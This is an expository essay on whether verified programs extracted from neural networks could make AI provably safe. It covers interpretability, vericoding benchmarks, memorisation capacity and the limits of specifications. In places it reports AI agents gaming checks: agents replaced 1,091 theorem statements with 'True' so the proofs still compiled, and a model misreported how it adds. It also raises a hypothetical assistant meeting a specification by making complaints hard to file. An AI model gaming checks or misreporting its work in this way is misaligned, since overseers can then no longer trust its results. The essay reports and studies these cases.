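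To try to connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment with the colon that ends certain lines of code had a weaker effect. The experiments show that the two models represent some information in related ways, but don't translate the ordinary model's whole computation.

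The same researchers write that fully interpreting the most capable models with their method will be infeasible, and they suggest seeking "to understand less". One could train a bridged sparse model only on situations that matter for safety, such as deception or refusals. They also hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for patterns that recur in larger models. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. A partial account of how a model refuses requests could still support an argument that the model is safe, but it could not replace the model because it would leave out nearly everything the model is useful for.

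### From attention to a weighted automaton

The methods so far look for a short program and then measure how well it matches. Agarwal and colleagues start from the other end, with a mathematical guarantee about the match. They convert a transformer with a single attention layer into a weighted automaton, a state machine with numerical weights. An automaton with r states has an r-by-r table of numbers M for each token, and its output for a text w₁w₂…wₙ is

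ν · M(w₁) · M(w₂) · … · M(wₙ) · τ,

where ν and τ are fixed lists of r numbers. There are standard algorithms for checking whether two weighted automata compute the same function, which is the kind of comparison one would want between a network and its replacement.

The first step writes attention as a running average. Let q be the query at the last position, and let each position i have the weight sᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ). The conversion reads the text from left to right and keeps two quantities, the total weight S and the average value f:

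Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ and fᵢ = (Sᵢ₋₁fᵢ₋₁ + sᵢvᵢ) / Sᵢ.

If two positions have values 2 and 5 and weights 1 and 3, the average is (2 + 15)/4 = 4.25, which is exactly what attention computes. (The published construction then divides by the total weight a second time, which looks like a slip, because f is already an average.)

The weights all depend on q, however, and q comes from the last token. When another token arrives, q changes, and every earlier position needs a new weight. The recurrent form therefore works only for one fixed final query and would have to start again for the next. A single layer that ignores positions could avoid this by keeping a separate running average for each possible last token, which would take 50,000 averages for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. This doesn't work for a second layer, because its query depends on the entire text so far.

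The second step builds a large table. Each row stands for a possible beginning of a text, each column for a possible ending, and each entry is the network's output for the two joined. If every row is a combination of r basic rows, an automaton with r states reproduces the network exactly on texts up to the chosen length. If the rows are only close to such combinations, the automaton's error on those texts is bounded by an amount that depends on how close they are.

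The table is far too large for a real vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion texts of at most two tokens, so a table with those as beginnings and endings has about 6 × 10^18 entries. The method also needs another table of the same size for each token. The number of entries grows exponentially with the maximum text length. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on real transformers, and they regard finding a more efficient way to build the automaton as an open problem. They suggest sampling the table or exploiting the structure of transformers.

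Even without the problem of size, a weighted automaton is a poor fit for some of the simplest things that attention does. For example, an attention head can give every position equal weight and output the share of a's in the text. This share can be recorded in a table where each row is a beginning made of one "a" followed by b's, i symbols in all, and each column is an ending made of j b's. Each entry is then 1/(i + j), and no finite set of rows is enough to build all the others as weighted sums. An automaton that computes this share exactly for texts of every length would therefore need infinitely many states, whereas the decompiled bracket program does the same calculation in its first line. How short an extracted program can be depends heavily on its language, and the languages with the best-developed proof tools may not suit a transformer.

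### How close a match would have to be

No method has yet produced a complete program that matches a useful language model with a proven limit on the error. Huang and colleagues produced complete programs, but only for networks that do a single task, and they measured agreement on random inputs without proving a limit on the error. Gao and colleagues' circuits come from models trained on real code, but each circuit covers one narrow behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues give a theoretical limit on the error but did not produce a program.

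The limit would also have to be very small, because a language model writes one token at a time and the differences can add up. Suppose someone proved that, after every possible text, the probabilities that the program and the model give to any set of next tokens differ by at most ε. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the difference could grow to 1,000 × ε. To keep it to at most 1%, ε could be no larger than 0.00001. Even if the program provably never wrote a certain kind of harmful answer, the model could still do so up to 1% of the time, or up to ten million times a day for a service that gives a billion answers a day.

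## Can AI systems write what they know as verified programs?

In vericoding, the route Tegmark now prefers, a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a person's specification. The program doesn't have to resemble anything inside the model, so no one has to show that the two match.

### A program that divides

Dafny, the language of Tegmark's 2023 demonstration, has a verifier built in. This Dafny program divides one whole number by another by repeated subtraction:

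```
method Divide(a: int, b: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires a >= 0 && b > 0
  ensures a == q * b + r && 0 <= r < b
{
  q := 0;
  r := a;
  while r >= b
    invariant a == q * b + r && r >= 0
  {
    q := q + 1;
    r := r - b;
  }
}
```

In vericoding, a person supplies the first three lines and the model writes the rest. The "requires" line is the precondition, and the "ensures" line is the postcondition, which defines the quotient q and the remainder r. To divide 17 by 5, the program subtracts 5 three times and stops with q = 3 and r = 2.

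Dafny can't run the loop for every possible a and b. It relies on the "invariant" line, which states something that stays true however often the loop repeats. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, list three conditions that such a loop invariant must meet:

1. It holds before the loop starts. Here q is 0 and r is a, so the invariant reads a = 0 × b + a.
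2. Every round preserves it. Adding 1 to q and subtracting b from r gives (q + 1)b + (r − b), which equals qb + r. The new r can't be negative, because the loop continues only while r is at least b.
3. When the loop ends, it implies the postcondition. The loop ends when r is less than b, and together with the invariant that is what the "ensures" line requires.

A line or two of algebra is enough to check each condition for all inputs and all rounds at once. Dafny also confirms that the loop ends, because r shrinks every time. But someone first has to think of a suitable invariant. For example, "r is never negative" meets the first two conditions but fails the third. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program.

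However, a language model can guess invariants, and a wrong guess only wastes time because the verifier rejects it. Pirzada and colleagues tried this on 499 problems about loops in C programs. Their system first looks for simple invariants without a language model, and this step alone solved 75 problems. With an open-weight model of 120 billion parameters running on one local machine, the system solved 431.

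### The benchmark behind the percentages

The success rates that Tegmark quoted in his 2025 talk come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust. About half were new, and the rest came from existing benchmarks. Sources for the whole collection include programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software libraries. Language models translated many of the specifications from one language to another.

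The researchers gave the tasks to nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. Most solutions needed fewer than 100 lines.

| Task | Number of tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code and proof in Dafny | about 2,300 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Write code and proof in Verus | about 2,200 | 30.9% | 44% |
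| Write code and proof in Lean | about 2,400 | 17.9% | 27% |
| Prove given code in Dafny | 782 | 89% | 96% |

Tegmark's figures are from the last column, so they describe nine models used together. When he says that success at proving given code rose from 68% to 96% in a year, he compares a single model from 2024 with a group of nine. The rise between single models is from 68% to 89%, which is still large.

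Bursuc and colleagues offer several reasons why the languages differ so much. Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit, and an automatic solver fills in most of the proof. Verus uses the fixed-size numbers of a real processor, so a proof must also show that no sum grows too large to store. Verus is also newer, and models have fewer examples of it to learn from. In Lean, the model has to write out much more of the argument, and the researchers think most models were trained on Lean proofs in mathematics rather than on proofs about code. A person writing Lean also sees what remains to be proved after every step, whereas the models were given this information only five times per task.

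Dafny, the language with the best scores, also offers the weakest assurance, because its results depend on a large solver that users have to trust. Metamath proofs can be checked with Tegmark's 300-line checker, and Lean proofs with a small kernel. Even with Lean, people need to know which parts they are trusting. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used a flaw in Lean to produce a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the proof used an option that makes Lean trust its compiler as well as its kernel, and that Lean's own list of the theorem's assumptions showed this. Lean's developers fixed the flaw within five days.

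Weak specifications also raise the scores. If the specification for the division program did not require the remainder to be less than b, a program that always returned q = 0 and r = a would be provably correct but useless. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Roughly a quarter of the successes therefore had valid proofs but solved a different problem from the one intended. On a separate set of 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, 42% were solved by at least one model, compared with 27% on the main set.

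The 82% for Dafny also mostly reflects the use of short, easy exercises. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares models on the same classical algorithms in all three languages, including advanced data structures and graph algorithms. GPT-5.3 Codex, a newer model than any in the 2025 study, solved 43% of these tasks in Dafny and 12% in each of the other two languages.

### From short functions to a compiler

Results on larger programs have improved the most since then. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, spent twelve years on formal verification, then turned mainly to random testing because proving large programs correct took too much labour to be practical. In a personal account of his career, he writes that the best models of late 2025 were much better at writing formal proofs than earlier ones. He had never used Lean, but with their help he soon proved a sizeable result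 connecting random data generation with Turing machines.

Donaldson suspects that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving an NP-hard problem. If so, models may be able to find proofs about code for the same reason they can write code. A programmer usually has an argument for why a program works, and the proof spells it out, but a trained network comes with no such argument. Donaldson doesn't expect AI to remove the limits on automatic verifiers, because a clever model cannot reduce the number of cases a verifier has to cover.

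In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole software projects. They translated parts of 43 real projects into Lean and wrote an average of 63 specifications for each. The agents had 90 minutes to write all the code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5 finished 27 projects, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications, but those it missed tended to depend on a few shared invariants that it never found. Slower models were still writing when the time ran out, so a longer limit might have raised their scores.

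In five cases, an agent replaced the project's algorithm with a simpler one that was correct and easier to prove, but less efficient. The agents proved all 250 specifications for the simpler versions but only 201 for the originals. The division program above is also inefficient. It takes a billion rounds to divide a billion by 1, and its specification allows this. Tegmark and Omohundro expect verified code to run about as fast as the network it replaces, but requiring a model to supply a proof favors code that is easier to prove, even if it is slower.

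The Lean version of CompCert is a strong candidate for the largest verified program written mainly by AI. CompCert is a compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor. Its theorem states that these instructions do only what the original program allows. The first verified version took about three person-years. CompCert had existed only in Rocq, which, like Lean, is a language for machine-checked proofs. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed AI agents that moved the verified core to Lean in about six weeks. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs, and only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with them gave technical direction.

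The agents had a great advantage because CompCert's designers had already worked out the algorithms, the theorems and why the theorems hold. The first review found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove. The Lean files still compiled without errors. Separate agents then compared the new statements with the originals, and the team repeated this review and repair until the statements were good enough to build on.

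The agents did write some new verified code afterwards. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve the Lean compiler and 24 hours to improve the Rocq one, with the main theorem still proved at the end. Programs compiled with the improved Lean version ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled with the original CompCert, while the improved Rocq version reduced running time by 2.3%. Each language had only one run, and part of the difference existed before the improvements began.

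Models have also built smaller verified systems without a human version to copy. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* that ten agents built a small programming language in a weekend. It has about 7,400 lines of Lean and 52 proved theorems, none of which he wrote.

The largest of these proofs concerns human-written code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used agents to help prove properties of xv6, an operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long and took 102 days, including the time to build its framework. One theorem is that when someone types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" in response, apart from listed errors. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. The researchers designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications,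 and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

### Where the knowledge came from

None of these programs contains knowledge that existed only in a network. People had published how to divide numbers, compile C and speed up loops long before any model trained on their descriptions. Vericoding turns such knowledge into reliable software, which is valuable, but Tegmark's plan needs models to export things that people don't already know how to program.

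AI systems have written what they know as verified programs in a few areas. In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaDev, which learned to build short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. Its routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human version, and engineers added its routines to a standard library for C++. AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and an automatic test to score each version. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires.

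Mathematics has many more examples. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Wang and colleagues say that many include Lean proofs, and they mention a reported proof of a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to The Next Web's article *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

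These results support Tegmark's plan in one important respect. What a network discovered is now code or a proof that people can use without the network. Anyone can check AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers against every possible ordering, so they can trust the routine without trusting AlphaDev.

But each system had an exact test of success, which checked that a list was sorted correctly, a product was correct or a proof was valid. The test guided the search and allowed people to accept the result. Translation and face recognition have no such test. A company could score a translation program against a set of human translations, but a high score would only be evidence that it works, because the program could still fail on other sentences.

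The programs and proofs that these systems wrote were also products of a skill rather than the skill itself. AlphaDev's network learned which instruction was worth trying next, but the 17 instructions don't contain that ability. Likewise, a Lean proof contains the argument that worked but not the model's ability to choose which arguments to try. People who want more discoveries still have to run the network. Someone who only wants a faster sorting routine can use it without the system that found it, but translation requires the skill itself.

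In their current project, Donaldson and his colleagues plan to verify the software that runs language models for users. This software has a clear specification because the weights and the preceding text mathematically determine the probabilities for the next token. A proof would show that the software performs this calculation correctly, but everything the network knows would stay in the weights.

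### How to test Tegmark's conjecture

To test whether the extractable share of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence, researchers could choose a task that a model does well, ask it to write an ordinary program for the task, and compare the two:

share exported = (program's score − score from guessing) / (model's own score − score from guessing).

They would repeat the test with several generations of models. The program couldn't contain or call a trained network, and the model couldn't fit the program to a large set of examples, because that would be learning the task again. The program would also need a size limit, or the model could fill it with a table of memorised answers. The choice of tasks would affect the result most. A test of sorting and arithmetic would give a share close to 100%, while a test of recognising faces and voices would probably give far less.

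The closest existing measurement comes from a digit-recognising network that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Goworek and colleagues, which scored about 50%, where guessing scores 10%. If Astra itself reads digits about as well as the trained network, which scored 97%, the exported share of its above-chance accuracy is (50 − 10)/(97 − 10), or 46%. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit would score 83% on the same scale. This result covers one model on one task, so it can't show a trend, and Astra wrote weights rather than ordinary code.

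Newer models write more verified code than older ones on vericoding benchmarks. Part of this improvement may come from longer reasoning and repeated attempts. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a repeat of 423 Lean tasks from the 2025 benchmark with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them, and the mid-priced and cheap models barely improved on those of the year before. These benchmarks contain only tasks with exact specifications, so they measure growth only in the knowledge that is easiest to export. The share of models' knowledge that is exported could therefore be rising or falling.

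### What a model can report about itself

The conjecture also depends on whether a model can describe its own calculations. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used attribution graphs to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

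That answer misdescribed how the model adds, but the method it described is correct. A program based on it would work, and a proof would confirm that. When the specification is exact, a model's false account of itself does no harm. If a model's account of how it translates were similarly plausible but false, a program based on it would translate poorly, and no proof would reveal the problem.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), a later Anthropic study, found that models have a limited but more direct ability to report on their internal activity. Jack Lindsey added a pattern of activity representing a concept to a model's internal calculation, then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. More capable models generally did better, a trend that fits Tegmark's conjecture. But naming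 one planted concept is much simpler than describing the thousands of interacting features a model uses to translate a sentence.

A model might be able to study a task from outside, try out rules, and write a program from what it found, without looking inside itself. The physicists whom Tegmark and Omohundro cite as an example worked out how objects fall by measuring them, not by examining how their own brains judge where a ball will land. This approach would avoid the weakness of self-reports, but the model would be making a new discovery rather than exporting what it already knows, and a short set of rules may not exist. Linguists studied grammar in this way for decades, but the translation programs built on their rules lost out to systems that learned from examples.

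Tegmark and Omohundro worried that models might need human-level intelligence to turn their knowledge into programs. This now seems less of a concern for tasks with an exact specification. Models already write verified software that would take experts months or years, although people still choose the goals and review the theorem statements. For the rest of a model's knowledge, human-level intelligence may not be enough. Tegmark estimates that people can code only a modest fraction of what they know. A model that was only as good as people at writing its skills as code would leave most of them in its weights, and people would have to run the network to use them.

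## Would the extracted program be small enough to verify?

Even if a model could write all its skills as code, the program might be enormous, and someone would still have to verify it. The binary adder needs only two rules because they cover infinitely many sums. Most facts don't follow from any rule. For example, you can't work out when a university was founded from its name. If a model's ability depends on countless such facts, narrow rules and exceptions, a faithful program will be about as long as the list of weights and no easier to understand.

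A better programming language would not remove this compression objection. There are 2^n possible lists of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter lists, so no language can shorten them all. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The length of the extracted program therefore depends on how much incompressible information the model holds.

### Invented people and random strings

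Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) used biographies of invented people to measure how much knowledge a language model stores. Each person had a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Recording which of 200 cities someone was born in takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and recording all six details takes 47.6 bits. Nobody can work out one detail from the others, so a model that knows them must have stored them.

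One experiment measured how much probability models with 1 million to 500 million parameters gave to the right details after training. A model that gives the right city a probability of one half gets credit for one bit less than a model that gives it a probability of one. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 presentations, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

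Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no meaning at all. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. If the trained model gives a string probability p, the number of bits it has memorised is

704 − log₂(1/p).

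The model has memorized 704 bits of a string if it predicts the string with certainty, and 0 if it does no better than guessing. The total over all strings grew with the amount of training data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar test on another family of small transformers, which stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter.

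### Nine billion lines

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 1.05 trillion parameters of Mistral Large 4 could hold

1.05 × 10¹² × 3.6 / 8 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹¹ bytes,

or about 470 gigabytes. At 50 bytes per line, that is about nine billion lines of code. It would be about five billion lines at 2 bits per parameter and two billion at 0.78. Readable code would need even more lines, because ordinary source code is repetitive and carries much less information than its length allows.

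For comparison, the operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, reports that the original proof covered 7,500 of those lines and was 200,000 lines long. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years. The proofs have since grown to 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*.

Nine billion lines of code would be about a million times the size of the seL4 kernel. At the rate of the original seL4 project, verifying them would take more than 200 billion lines of proof and 27 million person-years. AI systems that write proofs reduce the labour, but do not necessarily make the proofs shorter. Computers could still check a proof this long in pieces if the program divided into a million independent parts. If it did not, the proof could be far longer. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests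 that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. A million separate statements would then need a million times as much proof as one, while a single statement a million times as long would need a trillion times as much.

The estimate of nine billion lines extrapolates from models of at most 20 million parameters to one about 50,000 times larger. There is some evidence that knowledge keeps growing with size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, about increasingly obscure facts. Each tenfold increase in size raised the number of correct answers by roughly the same amount. But this test doesn't measure how many bits a model stores.

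Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. By the same estimate, Mistral Large 4 could store 150 times as much. It probably holds less useful knowledge than that, because many facts appear only a few times in real training data, and much of the text is worthless. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. An extracted program could also leave out any exact wording that the model memorised. But even if it needed only a thousandth of the nine billion lines, it would be about a thousand times as long as seL4.

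### A large table and a short program

The strongest reply to the compression objection is that a proof doesn't have to discuss every fact. The facts can sit in a large table while a short program uses them, and the proof can hold whatever the table contains. Here is a small example in Dafny:

```
method Answer(table: map<string, string>,
              banned: set<string>, question: string)
    returns (reply: string)
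  requires "No answer." !in banned
  ensures reply !in banned
{
  reply := "No answer.";
  if question in table && table[question] !in banned {
    reply := table[question];
  }
}
```

The program looks up a question and returns the stored reply, unless that reply is on a list of banned replies. The proof has two cases. The program returns either "No answer.", which cannot be on the list because of the "requires" line, or an entry that it has just checked. The same proof works whether the table has three entries or nine billion.

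Some findings suggest that language models might divide in this way. Tegmark predicted in 2023 that most of their parameters store facts. Li distinguishes facts, which a model has to store one by one, from skills such as reasoning, which newer models fit into fewer parameters. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did not recall a significantly larger number of obscure facts than older ones of the same size. But Li chose facts that can't be derived from others, so the result doesn't show what share of a model's knowledge such facts make up. Even the skills alone may require a large program. Li mentions a claim that a model with 7 billion parameters can now match a 2023 model with 70 billion on standard tests. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smaller model could still hold about 60 million lines of code.

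Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorised text from the rest of a model. They sorted components of the weights by curvature, a measure of how sharply the model's error rises when the weights change, and removed those associated with memorisation. The edited models recited much less of their training data and got worse at recalling facts. They could still reason logically and find facts in a text they were given, which a program would need to do if its facts were stored in an outside table. But they also got worse at arithmetic, which a short program can do. The weights evidently don't separate facts from skills the way a programmer would.

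The proof for the lookup program also has a limit. It holds for every possible table, including one full of errors or one that an attacker wrote, so it can guarantee only what the program enforces regardless of the table's contents. Suppose a medical program never recommends more than the maximum dose in its table. If the table lists ten times the safe maximum for some drug, the program may recommend an overdose even though the proof is valid.

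The software that runs language models, which Donaldson and his colleagues plan to verify, is an extreme case of the same division. The weights are the table, and the program that uses them can be short. A proof that this program works correctly for any weights establishes nothing about what it will write with a particular set of weights.

A computer can also check the table by going through its nine billion entries one at a time, if each entry has to meet a simple condition, such as a dose below a legal limit. Checking is much harder when entries matter in combination. Two replies that are harmless separately may together explain how to make a poison, and nine billion entries form about 4 × 10¹⁹ pairs.

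### When the knowledge is the rule

For many judgements, there is no short program to put beside the table. Consider a filter that should block threatening messages. One could write

```
if is_threat(message) then block(message)
```

and easily prove that no message gets through if the function is_threat flags it. But everything the filter needs to know is inside that function. "I know where you live" is helpful from a friend who is bringing dinner and alarming from a stranger after an argument. The same words may also be a joke or a line from a film.

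A table of all possible messages would be too large, since there are 10^100 messages of just 20 tokens. The function therefore needs rules that cover messages nobody has written yet, and the knowledge consists of those rules. A short program could add up a stored number for each word, but whether it recognised threats would depend entirely on the numbers. Proving that it does would also require a precise definition of a threat, which might be as long as the function itself.

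The best-known attempt to write such knowledge by hand is Cyc. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers common sense by stating in formal logic what people take for granted. In 1986, he estimated that it would need about 250,000 rules. When he died in 2023, it contained tens of millions of facts and rules but had never come close to the conversational range of that year's language models.

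Besides its size, Cyc had a problem with contradictions. Many everyday statements contradict each other out of context. For example, Dracula is a vampire, yet vampires don't exist. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Lenat's team therefore stopped trying to keep the whole collection consistent and divided it into contexts, called microtheories, that only had to be consistent internally. A program that uses such a collection has to decide which context applies, and that is often another judgement that can't be reduced to a short rule.

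Cyc is weak evidence that extraction would fail. Its staff had to think of each rule themselves, whereas an extraction method starts with a network that already performs the task, and AI systems can write rules much faster than people. Cyc is better evidence that the extracted program would be long, because forty years of work did not reduce common sense to a small set of principles.

### What replacing a network would cost

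Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that verified software could replace a network without losing performance is plausible for stored facts, at least in terms of speed. A program can look up one entry without reading the others, whereas an ordinary network uses nearly all its weights for every token. Some networks avoid part of that work by dividing their weights into "experts" and using only a few at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters in each run, yet its capacity for facts was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. Verified software can also be fast. seL4's developers say that it is two to ten times faster than comparable kernels.

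The claim that the replacement would be as capable has much less support. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that chatbots and machine-learned translators outperform anything people know how to code. For recognising threats or translating a novel, the weights may be the shortest possible algorithm. Even making a network readable has so far required a lot of extra computation, as with Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers.

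Tegmark and Omohundro also expect a network's skills to separate into modules, which would let people prove properties of each one separately. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether this happens in small networks. The networks learned to determine whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string of bits is odd. The tasks fell into two groups that shared no positions, so a programmer would write two functions with nothing in common.

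The researchers then tried to keep one group's main skill and delete the other's by removing units. The two skills were often entangled. Even after the researchers had removed as many units as they could without harming the first skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the second. The degree of entanglement varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random initialization. A network therefore may not have separate parts for functions that are separate in the ideal program.

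Michaud and colleagues trained a network further on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed whole units towards zero. This let them remove more units, and the unwanted skill did not come back. A developer might use such training to prepare a network for extraction, though these networks had only two hidden layers and each skill had an exact definition.

The same study found a reason developers can't always avoid the problem by training a small network for each skill. One task combined four simpler ones. Of 40 networks that also practised the simpler tasks, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, while none of the 40 that practised only the combined task did. The researchers call their task contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. But where a skill does depend on others in this way, a developer who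 wants a small program for it may first have to train a much broader network.

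## If the program is proved correct, what has been made safe?

A proof that a program is correct protects people only if the specification rules out the harm they are worried about. Some specifications are far easier to write than others. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. For a computer that uses passwords, the specification could be:

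for every user u and time t, if the computer opens a session for u at time t, then it received u's current password before t.

Sessions, messages and stored passwords are data inside the computer, so a verifier can handle this statement much as Dafny handles the division program. But the guarantee is narrow, since the computer still meets its specification when it lets in a thief who types a stolen password.

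One possible requirement is that an AI assistant never help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. Commenters on McCluskey's review of the 2023 plan argued that nobody knows how to define "virus" in terms of an AI system's inputs and outputs, and that "terrorist" and "help" are even harder to define. One of them pointed out that nobody can define "dog" this way either. The definition would have to be a mathematical function that takes the colour values of a picture and returns the probability that it shows a dog, and the best such function anyone has is a neural network trained on pictures. A proof that a program computes this function would show only that the program agrees with the network.

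In the same discussion, Omohundro answered that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Rules for dangerous equipment could begin as digital versions of the rules people already follow, such as those for biohazard laboratories. Many of his examples, like the rule that a program never reads outside its own memory, are as easy to formalise as the password rule. But he also includes the rule that robots don't harm people, which has the same problem as the rule about pathogens.

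### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, set out what a proof about a system's effects on the world would need. The first part is a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change its surroundings. The second is a safety specification, which states which changes are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which establishes a limit of the form

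(probability that the system breaks the specification, according to the world model) ≤ p.

A full proof makes p zero. The two examples above need very different versions of each part:

| Part | Computer with passwords | Assistant that must not help make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The messages an attacker could send | Biology, laboratories, and what readers might do with an answer |
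| Specification | No session without the right password | The chance that an answer contributes to a dangerous pathogen stays below a limit |
| Verifier | An ordinary program verifier | A proof that covers every prompt and everything that could follow from the answer |

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. World models range from none, through cause-and-effect models that human experts have checked, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to an encoding of everything people might want. One of the higher grades is a specification written in logic that relies on neural networks to recognise certain human concepts. If harm were one of those concepts, the problem with dogs would return, because the proof would assume that the network recognises harm correctly.

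A developer could replace harm with something easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the substitute. For example, if the specification for a medical assistant limited the number of complaints, the assistant could meet it by making complaints hard to file.

The world model may also be wrong. Suppose the chance of an error in it is at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model then does so in reality with probability at least

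(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a controller that acts once a second, with ε equal to one in a million, this guarantees a probability of about 92% over one day but only 7% over thirty days. The proof doesn't supply ε, so people have to estimate it from evidence, and the estimate may fail in a new situation or against an adversary.

### The Mars lander

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and won't yield strong guarantees about the physical world any time soon. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. The guarantee didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the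 risk to programming, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

The example shows that verifying a mission's software does not verify the whole mission, which nobody in this debate disputes. Dickson makes the stronger claim that building the missing models is infeasible. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its initial state. Scientists at Google produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data when they mapped one millionth of a human brain.

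A reader objected that the proposal was much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues' example is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list, and that rule is nearly as easy to specify as the password rule. The objection is fair, but the narrower rule would not stop someone from ordering a new virus. Tegmark and Omohundro describe that attack, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make its DNA. They want design software to reject any design that isn't provably safe for humans, and Dickson's argument applies fully to that requirement.

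Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life, and that people can prove limits on a system without simulating it. For example, a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k has total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

where v is its speed and x its distance from the resting point. In the ideal case E never changes, so x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. Omohundro also stressed that engineers would design new systems to be verifiable, and wouldn't have to prove things about whatever already exists. This is a good answer for machines. It is a poor one for immune systems or for readers of a chatbot's advice, because nobody designed them and nobody knows a similar quantity that limits what they do.

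### A model that is loose enough to be true

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gave a more general answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature, and it needs less data about the starting point. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more.

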